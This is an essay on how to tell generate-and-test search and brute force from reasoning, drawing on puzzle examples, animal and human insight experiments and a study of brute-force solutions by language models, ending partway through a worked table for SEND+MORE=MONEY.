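# Generate-and-Test Search and Reasoning: How to Tell a Thought Process from Brute-Force Trial

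## Generate-and-test, brute force and reasoning: the terms and the dispute

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in which one process produces possible solutions and another checks them until one passes. Reasoning is working out what the solution must be, or probably is, from what one already knows. Animals, people and computer programs do both, and most real problem solving mixes them. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed over whether the two methods differ in kind or only in degree. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know what sort of process produced a correct answer.

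Ana and Ben are each asked to find two whole numbers that add up to 100 and differ by 36. Ana tries 1 and 99, sees that they differ by 98, and moves on to 2 and 98. She continues in order until her thirty-second pair, 32 and 68, works. Ben notices that adding the sum to the difference gives twice the larger number, because the smaller one cancels out. So twice the larger is 136, the larger is 68, and the smaller is 32. Both get the same answer, but if the sum were a million and the difference stayed at 36, Ana would have to try 499,982 pairs, while Ben would still do one addition, one halving and one subtraction.

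### The terms

Each pair that Ana writes down is a candidate, or possible solution. Her rule for writing the next pair is the generator, and her check on the difference is the test. The search space is the set of all candidates that the problem's description allows, here the fifty pairs from 1 and 99 to 50 and 50. Its size depends on that description. If Ana had not noticed that the first number fixes the second, and had checked every combination of two numbers from 1 to 99, she would have faced 9,801 candidates for the same puzzle.

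Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, explained the method's appeal in *The Puzzle Principle*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. A computer can solve any problem by trial and error, without anyone knowing beforehand how to solve it, as long as we can recognise a solution. His example is a machine that builds a bridge by producing every possible arrangement of some boards and nails and checking whether each one spans the stream. The generator is easy to write because the arrangements need not make sense. But the machine is hopeless in practice, because there are too many arrangements to try. Minsky supposes a thousand ways to attach two boards, a million to connect three and a billion to nail four together. He attributes the problem to the lack of a connection between generator and test, since a near miss has no effect on what the machine builds next.

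Ana's trial was exhaustive, so it was certain to find the answer within fifty tries. Drawing pairs out of a hat and putting each one back would be random trial, which takes fifty draws on average and might take far more. Exhaustive and random trial are both brute force because they use knowledge of the problem only to test each candidate, not to choose which one to try next. Guided trial also uses that knowledge to choose candidates. Suppose Cleo tries 25 and 75, which are 50 apart, too far, and then 35 and 65, which are 30 apart, too close. She uses those two results to narrow the search and finds 32 and 68 on her third guess.

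A heuristic is a rule that steers a search towards some candidates and away from others, and it can mislead. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, give an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of three disks of different sizes from the left peg to the right one. The player moves one disk at a time, can use the middle peg, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Most people start by moving the smallest disk to the middle peg, to keep the right peg clear for the largest. This mistake forces them to make backward moves later or leaves the stack on the wrong peg.

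Ben made an inference. He came to believe that the larger number is 68 on the basis of other beliefs that he took to support it. Dev solved the same puzzle last week and remembers the answer, so he neither searches nor infers. He uses a lookup table, a store of ready-made answers. Öllinger and Goel give the example of 3 × 4. Most adults remember the answer, so for them it is not a problem at all, but a seven-year-old who is learning to multiply has to apply rules to get it. In principle such a store could be enormous, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined one big enough for a machine to carry on a conversation by using it.

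Real solvers rarely fit one label. Ana subtracts correctly thirty-two times, and each subtraction is a small inference. Ben's derivation is clean, but it doesn't show how he thought of adding the sum to the difference. He may have seen it at once, or he may have tried multiplying them first, got nowhere, and not mentioned it.

### One process or two

Herbert Simon, who built some of the earliest AI programs with Allen Newell, would have expected that some trial and error went unmentioned. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) sketches an ant's path across a rippled beach and shows it, unlabelled, to a friend. It could be the track of a skier or a sailing boat, or the course of a student's search for a proof in geometry. The ant's path is crooked because the ant knows roughly where home is but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each one as it comes. On this view, the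 student is in much the same position. She tries a step, checks whether the result seems closer to the theorem, and continues or backs up.

He had already stated the general thesis in 1962: human problem solving, at its most insightful as well as its most blundering, involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". The selectivity comes from the results of earlier tries and the memory of similar problems. Even a little of it can greatly shorten a search. A safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, has 100¹⁰ combinations, and a blind search would go through half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever any one dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs about fifty tries per dial, or five hundred in all. The clicks make an impossible job easy by adding information about partial success to the search,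 without giving the burglar any new faculty.

Simon deliberately compared human problem solving with evolution, whose simplest scheme also consists of a generator and a test. Mutation and the crossover of chromosomes produce new forms, and natural selection culls them. He saw no need to credit human problem solvers with anything more sophisticated. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* matches Newell and Simon's "generate and test" with the philosopher Karl Popper's trial and error-elimination and the psychologist Donald Campbell's blind variation and selective retention. Simon also extended his claim beyond neat puzzles. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* argues that the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that there is no reason to think AI systems would need unknown new concepts to cross it.

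A search program can also look purposeful. Means-ends analysis, Newell and Simon's best-known strategy, measures the distance between the current state and the goal and looks for a move that reduces it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, the largest disk has to reach the target peg, but the medium disk is in its way, and the smallest disk is in the way of the medium one. A written record of the run reads like a series of reasons, but the two sides disagree about whether this means the program has reasons.

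The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century held that the best thinking differs from trial, however selective. They were reacting to the behaviourist doctrine that animals solve problems by trial and error alone, and Wolfgang Köhler offered chimpanzees as counterexamples. Max Wertheimer's favourite human example was the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10. Instead of adding them one by one, Gauss paired 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on, which makes five elevens, or 55. Wertheimer called this productive thinking, as opposed to reproductive thinking, which repeats a learned routine. For the Gestaltists, the solver restructures the problem, much as a line drawing of a cube can suddenly flip, and the new structure contains the answer.

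This is partly right. The pairing shows why the sum is 55, and it works for any series from 1 to *n*. The sum is always *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which for 100 gives 5,050. Ana knows that 32 and 68 work, but she has no idea why, and her result doesn't carry over to other problems. Still, "restructuring" names the event without explaining how it happens, and Öllinger and Goel, who are sympathetic, concede that the Gestaltists' language was sometimes vague and hard to formalise.

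The school's own evidence is also less one-sided than its slogans. Karl Duncker, another Gestaltist, asked people to think aloud about how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that also destroy healthy tissue. They proposed sending the rays down the oesophagus, making the healthy tissue less sensitive, or inserting a protective wall, before some of them arrived at weak rays that converge on the tumour. This is a form of trial, though they were trying principles of solution rather than random movements. Öllinger and Goel credit Duncker with anticipating Newell and Simon's idea of search through a problem space. A follower of Simon can therefore say that restructuring is also a search, over ways of describing the problem. A Gestaltist can answer that somebody still has to recognise the right description, and that this recognition is what needs explaining.

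### Searching while reasoning

On another view, what makes reasoning special is that the solver takes each step because the earlier ones support it, which requires no sudden insight. Two solvers could write the same lines in the same order and still differ in why they took each step. The idea is much older than Gestalt psychology, and its classic statements describe a lot of searching.

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, divides reason into two abilities. Sagacity finds the intermediate ideas that link one thing to another. Illation, his other word for inference, perceives the connection at each link of the chain. In an earlier chapter, he gives the example of proving that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. Nobody can see this by laying the three angles against the two, so the mind has to look for other angles that equal both. (A usual choice is to draw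 a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side; the three angles that meet at that corner match the triangle's own and together make a straight line.) Locke calls this whole process reasoning and describes it as a search. He admits that the search can go badly, with people "long poring in the dark" for one proof and ready to forget it before they have found the next.

So for Locke a person can search and reason in the same act. Search brings the intermediate idea to mind, and inference is seeing that it connects. Each step must be evident in itself or supported by a further idea. When someone does not perceive even a probable connection, the resulting opinions are "the effects of chance and hazard", and a conclusion drawn without seeing the links shows only that the person wants it to be true. Locke does not specify how the idea must come to mind, so his account allows Ben to try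 six useless combinations before the useful one, provided that Ben then sees why it works.

Descartes is usually the model of the opposite temperament. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise that he probably wrote in the 1620s, he allows only two sure routes to knowledge, intuition and deduction. Intuition is a conception so clear that it leaves no room for doubt. Deduction moves from one intuited point to the next, much as we know that the last link of a long chain connects with the first because we have followed it link by link. Yet Rule VII also requires enumeration, an orderly survey of everything that bears on the question, and his example is generate-and-test. To find the best anagram of a name, he advises fixing an order for the rearrangements, so that none comes up twice, and sorting them into classes, so that it is clear where a solution is most likely to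 be found. The sorting matters because ten different letters can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Descartes objected to disorderly trial, not to trial as such. Elsewhere in the treatise he warns code-breakers against random guessing, even though luck is sometimes quicker than method, because he thought the habit dulled the mind.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, take Locke's talk of searching literally. They define reasoning in language models, AI systems that learn to predict text, as a search for a connection, through intermediate concepts, between the concepts in the input and those in the output. Formally, the system starts from an input *x*, computes a state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, and halts at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition. Both the choice of the next step and when to stop must depend on the intermediate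 states, so having several steps is not enough on its own.

In the puzzle, Cleo meets this definition. Ana meets only half of it. She stops when a pair passes, but how a pair fails never changes what she tries next. The definition seems a fair way to separate guided trial from brute force, but it does not separate guided trial from inference, because a state can prompt the next one without supporting it. Support was the half of Locke's account that he called illation. Nwadike and colleagues address it separately, by asking for evaluations that check whether the written steps are valid and whether they faithfully reflect how the system got its answer.

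### What the answer leaves open

Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev all wrote "32 and 68", so their answers don't show how each of them found the numbers. The same is true of AI systems. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work through its next problem step by step, while the second may need little more than familiarity with the pattern. A wrong answer doesn't rule out reasoning, because Ben could reason well and then halve 136 incorrectly.

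Even a proof, which consists of reasons and establishes that a theorem is true, does not show how much reasoning went into finding it. Locke already distinguished finding the intermediate ideas of a demonstration from setting them out clearly and from following them. A program that generated every string of symbols in order and passed each to a proof checker would eventually print a valid proof of any theorem that had one. A reader could see how every line follows from the others, though the program understood none of those steps.

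Anyone judging a solver therefore needs evidence about the process, and has five things to ask.

1. What did the solver attempt? Finished answers leave out the discarded candidates, and solvers do not always report them. A page of abandoned formulas in Ben's wastebasket would change the picture.
2. How much of the search space did it try? Ana went through thirty-two pairs out of fifty, Cleo three. A small share suggests guidance, or luck, and the share means little until the judge has settled how to describe the space.
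3. Where did the candidates come from? They may have come from a fixed order, from chance, from a heuristic or from memory. A generator that is good now may owe its quality to a great deal of earlier trial.
4. What did the failures do? Cleo's second pair depended on how her first had failed. Ana would have written 2 and 98 whatever the difference between 1 and 99 had turned out to be.
5. Why did the solver take each step? Ben may have seen that the smaller number would cancel, or he may have copied a line that he once saw in a textbook. A changed puzzle can help to tell. Give him the product of the two numbers, 2,176, in place of their difference, and if he adds that to 100 and halves the result, he never understood the trick.

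## Reconstructing the attempts behind a sudden solution

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who could let himself out of the front garden by putting his head under the latch of the iron gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched Tony learn this and didn't think he understood latches, though a visitor might well have thought so. Morgan writes in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that Tony began by running up and down the low wall beside the gate and pushing his head between the bars in different places to look at the road. After three or four minutes, he happened to do this beneath the latch and lifted it. He had already pulled his head out and was looking elsewhere when he noticed the gate moving. From then on, Morgan waited for him to lift the latch himself. Tony needed about a dozen outings, over nearly three weeks,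 to learn to go straight to the right gap.

Morgan doubted that Tony was even trying to get out at first. He thought the dog was only looking at the road. His rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. The rule is easy to apply to Tony because Morgan saw the three weeks of fumbling. If he had seen only the last outing, he could have suspected a lucky accident but couldn't have pointed to one.

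Morgan also applied the canon where he had no such record, and there his argument is weaker. The writer Andrew Wilson described a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and always lost it down a drain at the far end. One day the dog ran directly to the drain and caught the rabbit as it arrived. Wilson credited the dog with knowing that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought that the sight of the rabbit had brought the drain to mind, and that the dog simply ran there. L. T. Hobhouse, who also experimented on animals, objected that the dog wanted the rabbit, not the drain, so it must have judged that the rabbit would soon be there. Morgan answered that he had meant much the same thing. Neither man believed that the dog understood geometry, but it had done something new, and nobody had seen it practise. Although a record of fumbling is good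 evidence against insight, the lack of one is poor evidence for insight, because the dog may have practised unobserved.

### Thorndike's cats

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, found a way to record an animal's attempts at a problem. In experiments published in 1898, he shut hungry cats in small wooden cages with food in view outside. A simple act opened the door, such as clawing a loop of cord or pressing a lever, and some of the harder cages required two or three acts. A typical cat clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach until it happened to hit the loop. Thorndike timed every escape and plotted the times in order. One cat's first eight escapes from a cage with a loop at the front took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28, 20 and 30 seconds. Its last eight, out of twenty-four, took between 5 and 10 seconds each.

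If the cat had seen how the loop worked, we would expect one slow escape followed by fast ones. Instead, the times fall unevenly, which suggests that success was strengthening one movement while the useless ones died out. But the shape of the curve isn't decisive. In the easiest boxes the times dropped within a few trials. Thorndike read those steep curves as easy associations, but someone looking for understanding could read them as evidence of it.

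Thorndike's best control was a box with no mechanism for the cat to understand. He opened it whenever the cat licked itself or, in other runs, whenever it scratched itself. The cats learned this too, and in time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue. Since they could learn a connection that made no sense, they could have learned to claw a loop without understanding it either. The boxes couldn't show how a cat would behave when it had a chance to understand, because a string that runs over a pulley to a bolt gives a cat very little information about how the box opens.

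### Köhler's chimpanzees

In Wolfgang Köhler's tasks, the animal could see everything it needed. In the best-known one, which he describes in *The Mentality of Apes*, six chimpanzees jumped for a banana that hung too high to reach. One of them, Sultan, gave up jumping and paced about. Then he stopped in front of a wooden box, tipped it towards the fruit, climbed on it and tore the banana down. The episode lasted about five minutes, but only a few seconds passed between his pause at the box and his first bite.

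For Köhler, a genuine solution breaks sharply with what came before, runs as one continuous action and fits the layout of the whole situation from its first movement. He called this insight, and *The irreconcilability of insight* (2024) credits him with being the first to use the word as a technical term for intelligent reasoning that goes beyond trial-and-error learning. Besides speed, he considered which movements the animals failed to make. In one test he tied fruit to the middle of a string that ran at a slant from a heavy object outside the bars to the edge of the cage. Pulling along the string was useless, and the animal had to pass the string's free end sideways from gap to gap until the fruit came within reach. Chimpanzees moving at random should have tried many directions, but Köhler saw only two, along the string and sideways towards the solution. Four animals solved it, and two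 others never got beyond pulling along the string. Pulling first was sensible, because there was no other way to find out whether the string would come loose.

This led Köhler to sort errors by what they reveal. A *good error* fails but makes sense in the situation. When the fruit lay beyond the reach of either of his two bamboo sticks, Sultan laid one on the ground and pushed it forward with the other until its tip touched the fruit. He could not pull the fruit in this way, but he had correctly seen that he needed more length. A second kind comes from not understanding the conditions of the task, as when an animal moves a box from a stable position to an unstable one. The third kind, crude stupidities, consists of old solutions repeated out of habit. Sultan once dragged a box to the bars when the fruit was on the ground outside, where a box was no help. Köhler listed eight of these and noted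 that the animals were often tired or agitated at the time. None looked to him like random movement, because each had been a real solution to some earlier problem. So a judge who only counts failures misses any understanding those failures show.

Köhler's records are also much messier than his reputation suggests. *The irreconcilability of insight* describes chimpanzees that suddenly stacked boxes after a period of inaction. In Köhler's book, the idea of fetching a second box does often come suddenly, but the animal then waves the box above the first one as if it did not know what to do next, and gets it to stay there by what Köhler calls blind trying. A young chimpanzee called Koko fetched a box and reached the fruit within a quarter of an hour on his first test, but couldn't repeat it a few minutes later. Over the following days he ignored the box, stared at it, sat on it and attacked it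 in a rage, and he solved the problem again only after nineteen days. Even Sultan's most famous discovery, fitting one bamboo stick into another, came after an hour of failure. By the keeper's account, he was playing idly with the two sticks when they happened to line up. He pushed one into the other and ran straight to the bars to use the longer stick.

Köhler replied that the accident matters less than what the animal does with it, and compared it with accidental discoveries in science. I think he is right, though this is a retreat from the simple picture. He also anticipated a more serious objection, that his chimpanzees had spent years in the forest before he met them and might have learned their solutions there. He granted that they had probably handled branches, but denied that this was enough. Earlier experience would count against insight only if chance and reward had already built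 up the whole chain of actions, which he found hard to believe but could not check.

### Pigeons with a known past

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, could check this because they gave the birds the relevant experience themselves. Pigeons don't normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things. The experimenters taught their birds to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot placed at different points around the edge of the chamber. In separate sessions, with the box fixed in place, the birds learned to climb on it and peck a toy banana overhead. The experimenters also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was there.

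The experimenters then hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. Each stopped underneath the banana, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. A fourth bird did the same after the experimenters dimmed some very bright lights. Seven other birds had different training histories.

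| What the bird had learned | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a spot, climbing and pecking, not jumping or flying | 4 | All four solved it |
| The same, but with jumping and flying left alone | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it at about seven |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing with no target | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
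| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but no climbing; the box already stood under the banana | 2 | Stretched upwards and gave up |

The bird that took more than fourteen minutes pushed the box around without any apparent aim until the box was in the right place, then climbed up and pecked. An observer who saw only the last few seconds would have seen much the same ending as with the successful birds.

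Epstein and colleagues point out that their successful birds solved the problem suddenly, directly and continuously, and so met Köhler's criteria. This doesn't vindicate the theory Köhler was attacking, because the combination was new and nobody had rewarded the complete sequence. By his own rule about earlier experience, the pigeons should count as insightful, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up the criteria. Meeting the criteria shows that the solver did not assemble the solution by trial during the test, but not that it surveyed the situation and understood it, because parts learned separately, over weeks of reward, can combine just as smoothly.

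According to the experimenters, the birds had learned to climb the box when they saw it under the banana, so by pushing it there they created the cue for their own next action. But the experimenters admitted that it was unclear why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, the step that looks most like understanding. Birds that had learned to push but not to peck the banana ignored the banana, and began pushing towards it once they had learned to peck. The experimenters compared this to "functional generalization", in which an animal treats two things alike because they have played a similar role, but that label doesn't explain much. Later, Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, reported a bird that also had to open a door to get at the box, and it too combined its trained behaviors quickly.

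None of this proves that Sultan solved his problem as the pigeons did, since two animals can do the same thing for different reasons. Other observations in Köhler's book are more telling than the sudden rush for the box. Once, after joining bamboo tubes for some time, Sultan was about to push a thin tube into a thick one. He stopped, turned the thick tube round, looked at its other end and dropped both. Köhler found that natural nodules blocked the thick tube at both ends. If Sultan had been joining tubes merely out of habit, he would have tried to join these too. When Köhler cut one of the nodules away, Sultan joined the tubes at once.

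### Sudden to the solver

Unlike pigeons, people can report on their own progress. In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987), Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every fifteen seconds how "warm" they were, meaning how close to a solution they felt. Some problems were ordinary algebra, and others were insight puzzles. In one puzzle, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs, by unraveling it lengthwise and tying the two parts together. On algebra, the ratings tended to climb as people worked, while on the insight puzzles they stayed fairly flat until shortly before the answer. People could also predict to some extent which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight puzzles.

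A year earlier, Metcalfe had reported that when people felt they were getting steadily warmer on an insight puzzle, they were more likely to be heading for a wrong answer. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people experience the solution as sudden at the time, rather than only describing it that way afterwards.

Flat warmth ratings are much weaker evidence about how people reach a solution. Simon's burglar, working on a safe that doesn't click, tries one combination after another, learns nothing from any of them, and is as cold on the last failure as on the first. When the door finally opens, his warmth ratings would look like those of someone who had an insight, although he used only brute force. Flat ratings rule out progress that the solver can feel, and blind search produces none.

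Later work supports the finding that insight feels sudden, but also shows that gradual progress can precede it. Kizilirmak and colleagues (2018) gave people verbal riddles and found that warmth rose more abruptly when the solution came with an "Aha!" than when it did not. This is a fairer comparison than insight puzzles against algebra, because the type of problem stays the same. Ellis, Glaholt and Reingold (2011), in *Eye Movements Reveal Solution Knowledge Prior to Insight*, tracked people's eyes as they solved anagrams with five letters, four that made a word and one that did not belong. Several seconds before people answered, they began to spend less and less time looking at the useless letter, even when they said that the answer had simply popped into their heads. They had been gradually narrowing down the candidates without knowing it, so a sincere report that there were no earlier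 steps can be wrong.

### The mutilated chessboard

Some puzzles can be solved only when the solver describes them differently. For example, removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. If each domino covers two adjacent squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining board?

Most people start laying dominoes, on paper or in their heads, and keep ending up with two squares they can't cover. *In Search of Insight* (Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, 1990) mentions a graduate student in chemical engineering who spent 18 hours on the problem and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Failed attempts prove that no tiling exists only if they exhaust every possibility, and the program Kaplan and Simon used for this search had to place 758,148 dominoes.

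The short solution uses the colours and doesn't require the solver to try any tilings. Adjacent squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover the board.

Kaplan and Simon tested what makes people think of the colours by using four boards with the same logical structure. One was blank, one had coloured squares, one had the words "black" and "pink" printed on alternate squares, and one had "bread" and "butter". People with the blank board took longest and needed the most hints, while those with the bread and butter board were the quickest. People treat the colours on a chessboard as decoration because they are so familiar, but "bread" and "butter" are odd enough there to make people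 wonder why they were included. The two words also go together, which hints at pairs.

From this, Kaplan and Simon argued that insight is itself a search. The solver first searches among tilings and, when that fails, among descriptions of the problem. The number of possible descriptions is also enormous, so she again needs something to narrow the search. A cue on the board can do that, and so can looking for whatever stays the same from one failure to the next. On this puzzle, the two squares left over after each failed tiling always have the same colour, and people who noticed this tended to find the proof soon afterwards. Kaplan and Simon studied this by having people think aloud, as Duncker had done before he drew his trees of attempted solutions.

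This work gives followers of Simon the strong reply to the Gestaltists that they needed, because it identifies what might produce a restructuring and shows that changing the cues changes the speed of solution. It doesn't entirely settle the matter. Stellan Ohlsson's theory of *representational change* keeps the Gestalt idea of an impasse but gives it a mechanism. The solver gets stuck because her first description of the problem contains assumptions that rule out the answer. She gets unstuck when an assumption loosens or a familiar unit breaks up into parts.

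Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tested this with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver had to make true by moving only one stick. In VI = VII + I, people move a stick from the seven to the six and get VII = VI + I. In III = III + III, they have to turn the upright stick of the plus sign to make a second equals sign, which gives III = III = III. The second problem was far harder even though it has few sticks and few possible moves, so the size of the search can't explain the difficulty. It is hard because people assume they should change the numbers and leave the signs alone, and they don't expect an equation to have two equals signs.

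A defender of the search account can say that these assumptions are simply misleading heuristics. The theories are then close, and I doubt that the chessboard results alone can separate them. The disagreement is over whether the solver finds the new description by looking for it or whether it comes to her once something stops blocking it. A surprising result from Reverberi and colleagues (2005) fits the second view better. They gave matchstick problems to patients with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, a region that helps people plan and keep to a task. On the hardest type, 82 per cent of these patients succeeded, against 43 per cent of healthy people. If solving these problems depended on a deliberate search among descriptions, the damage should have made them harder. Simon's side could still answer that the damage removed a bad heuristic.

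Anyone trying to reconstruct an attempt faces the same difficulty under both theories. Unlike a rejected tiling, a rejected way of seeing the board usually leaves no marks on paper, and the solver may not have noticed having it.

### Brainteasers and language models

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to make the distinction for language models in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They used 242 maths puzzles and 236 logic puzzles that users of a puzzle website had rated as especially hard. Many have both a short, clever solution and a long, plodding one. The researchers called a solution brute force if it went through the possibilities systematically until one worked. Typical signs were computer code, guess-and-check, or more calculation than a person could practically do. They called a solution creative if it reframed the problem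 or found a shortcut.

In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain amount, they would have equal sums. If Sandy gave Sue that amount instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's sum to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of the time, correctly worked out from the first two statements that Sandy's and Sue's sums are in the ratio 5 to 7. It then wrote that "a direct check" gave 384,615 for Sandy and 538,461 for Sue. Sandy must have 5*k* dollars and Sue 7*k*, so a direct check could mean testing up to 142,857 values of *k*.

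When the researchers told it to avoid brute force, o3 treated the moving digit algebraically. Suppose that Sue's sum has *n* digits, the first of which is *d*, and call the rest *R*. Then Sue has *d* × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + *R*, and Sandy has 10*R* + *d*. Putting these into the ratio gives

65*R* = *d*(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

The right-hand side has to be divisible by 5 and by 13. The bracket is never divisible by 5 when *n* is greater than 1, so *d* must be 5. Since 13 doesn't divide 5, it must divide the bracket. The only trial left is to check the few values of *n* that give sums of up to a million, and only 6 works. So *R* is 38,461, and the two sums follow.

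The researchers tested seven models on all the puzzles. A plain prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, and a second prompt asked for rigour and discouraged guessing. In some runs the model also received a hint. The table gives the percentage of solutions that used brute force.

| Model | Maths, plain prompt | Maths, rigour and hint | Logic, plain prompt | Logic, rigour and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
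| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 36.4 | 35.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 33.6 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 6.0 |

The human solutions from the website used brute force in about 13 per cent of the maths puzzles and 10 per cent of the logic puzzles. With the plain prompt, o3 was close to the human rate on maths and well above it on logic. When the prompt called for rigour and included a hint, o3 fell below the human rate on both. The puzzles on which o3 and people used brute force were not always the same. Only o3 used it on 9.5 per cent of the maths puzzles, and only the human solution did on another 7.5 per cent.

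Han and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models use brute force less, and that prompting reduces it further. Their figures only partly support this. The three models at the bottom of the table do use it less than the other four. But with the plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3 used brute force more often than the smallest model on the maths puzzles, although it solved 58 per cent of them against the smallest model's 17 per cent. The extra prompting made no difference to the 14B model on maths, and the smallest model used more brute force on logic with the extra prompting than without it. Accuracy and method are partly separate, so both should be measured. On maths, o3 halved its use of brute force while its accuracy rose only from 79.6 to 81.2 per cent.

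The percentages also depend on the labeller, o3, which judged its own solutions as well as the other models'. The researchers hand-checked its correctness verdicts on twenty solutions from each model and found no mistakes. Judging whether a solution is brute force is harder. Their definition includes any guess-and-check, so it would probably have applied to Cleo, who used each failed guess to choose the next. It also includes heavy computation, which may follow from a good derivation.

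A more basic limitation is that o3 judged only the models' written solutions. Like the visitor at Morgan's gate, it did not see the attempts that came before. A model that searched at length and then wrote up only the elegant argument would pass as insightful, and a prompt that discourages guessing may change the write-up more than the search. Hidden attempts also distort a system's test scores.

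One of their examples shows how much the label given to a step can matter. The puzzle asks for a whole number that is not a palindrome but whose cube is one. (The answer is 2,201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601.) A DeepSeek model tried small numbers in order, found no solution and settled on 26. It calculated the cube as 17,576, noticed that this wasn't a palindrome, retried several earlier numbers and finally answered 26 anyway. In a separate exercise, the researchers had o3 break solutions like this one into steps and mark each step as creative or rudimentary. It marked the orderly checking as rudimentary and only the jump to 26 as creative.

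## Measuring how much of the search space was tried

Whether a step looks creative or rudimentary depends on who labels it. A count of candidates is less open to opinion. If a solver has *b* choices at each of *d* steps, there are *bᵈ* possible sequences, which for Simon's safe, with a hundred settings on each of ten dials, means 100¹⁰. Let *N* be the size of the space and *n* the number of candidates that the solver tried, including the successful one. A simple measure of selectivity is

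log₂(*N*/*n*),

which gives a score in bits. One bit means that the solver tried half the space, two bits a quarter, and ten bits about a thousandth. Ana, who tried 32 of the fifty pairs, scores 0.6 bits, and Cleo, who tried three, scores 4.1. The burglar who listens for clicks and needs about 500 tries scores 57.

The score also shows how likely luck alone would be to produce a result. Someone who draws pairs from a hat without putting them back has a 3 in 50 chance of matching Cleo by finding the answer within three draws. If there is only one solution, the probability of scoring at least *s* bits by luck is 2⁻ˢ, so opening the safe in 500 tries by luck is very unlikely.

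*N* depends on how the judge describes the space. If the judge counts 9,801 combinations instead of fifty pairs, Ana's score rises to 8.3 bits, although she did the same thing. This problem matters less when two solvers face the same problem, because *N* cancels when their scores are compared. Cleo's score is higher than Ana's by log₂(32/3), or 3.4 bits, in either space.

Dev remembers the answer, writes it down at once and scores 5.6 bits, the maximum for this puzzle and the same score as Ben. The count starts when the puzzle arrives, but Dev may have found the answer last week by trying the pairs in order. A high score is therefore good evidence that the solver knew something, but that knowledge may have come from an earlier search.

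### SEND + MORE = MONEY

Henry Dudeney published this puzzle in 1924. Each letter stands for a different digit, no number begins with zero, and the sum must be correct.

```
    S E N D
  + M O R E
  ---------
  M O N E Y
```

The puzzle has eight letters, so a solver who only tries digits has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,814,400 possible assignments. A person can try far fewer by looking at the columns.

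Two four-digit numbers add up to less than 20,000, so M = 1. In the thousands column, S + 1, plus a possible carry, has to produce O and carry 1. The total can't exceed 11, so O is 0 or 1, and since M is already 1, O = 0. Then S is 9 if there is no carry from the hundreds column, or 8 if there is one. The hundreds column adds only E, 0 and a possible carry, so it can reach 10 only if E is 9 and a carry comes in. That would make N = 0, but O is already 0, so the hundreds column doesn't carry and S = 9.

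Since N and E are different, the hundreds column must have received a carry, so N = E + 1. In the tens column, N + R plus any carry equals E + 10. Substituting E + 1 for N shows that R plus the carry is 9. S is already 9, so R = 8 and the units column carries 1.

The digits from 2 to 7 remain. In the units column, D + E = Y + 10. Y is at least 2, so D + E is at least 12, and only 5 + 7 and 6 + 7 are large enough. E can't be 7, because N would then be 8, so D = 7 and E is 5 or 6. If E were 6, N would be 7, but D is already 7. So E = 5, N = 6 and Y = 2, and the sum is 9,567 + 1,085 = 10,652.

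| What the solver has worked out | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,814,400 |
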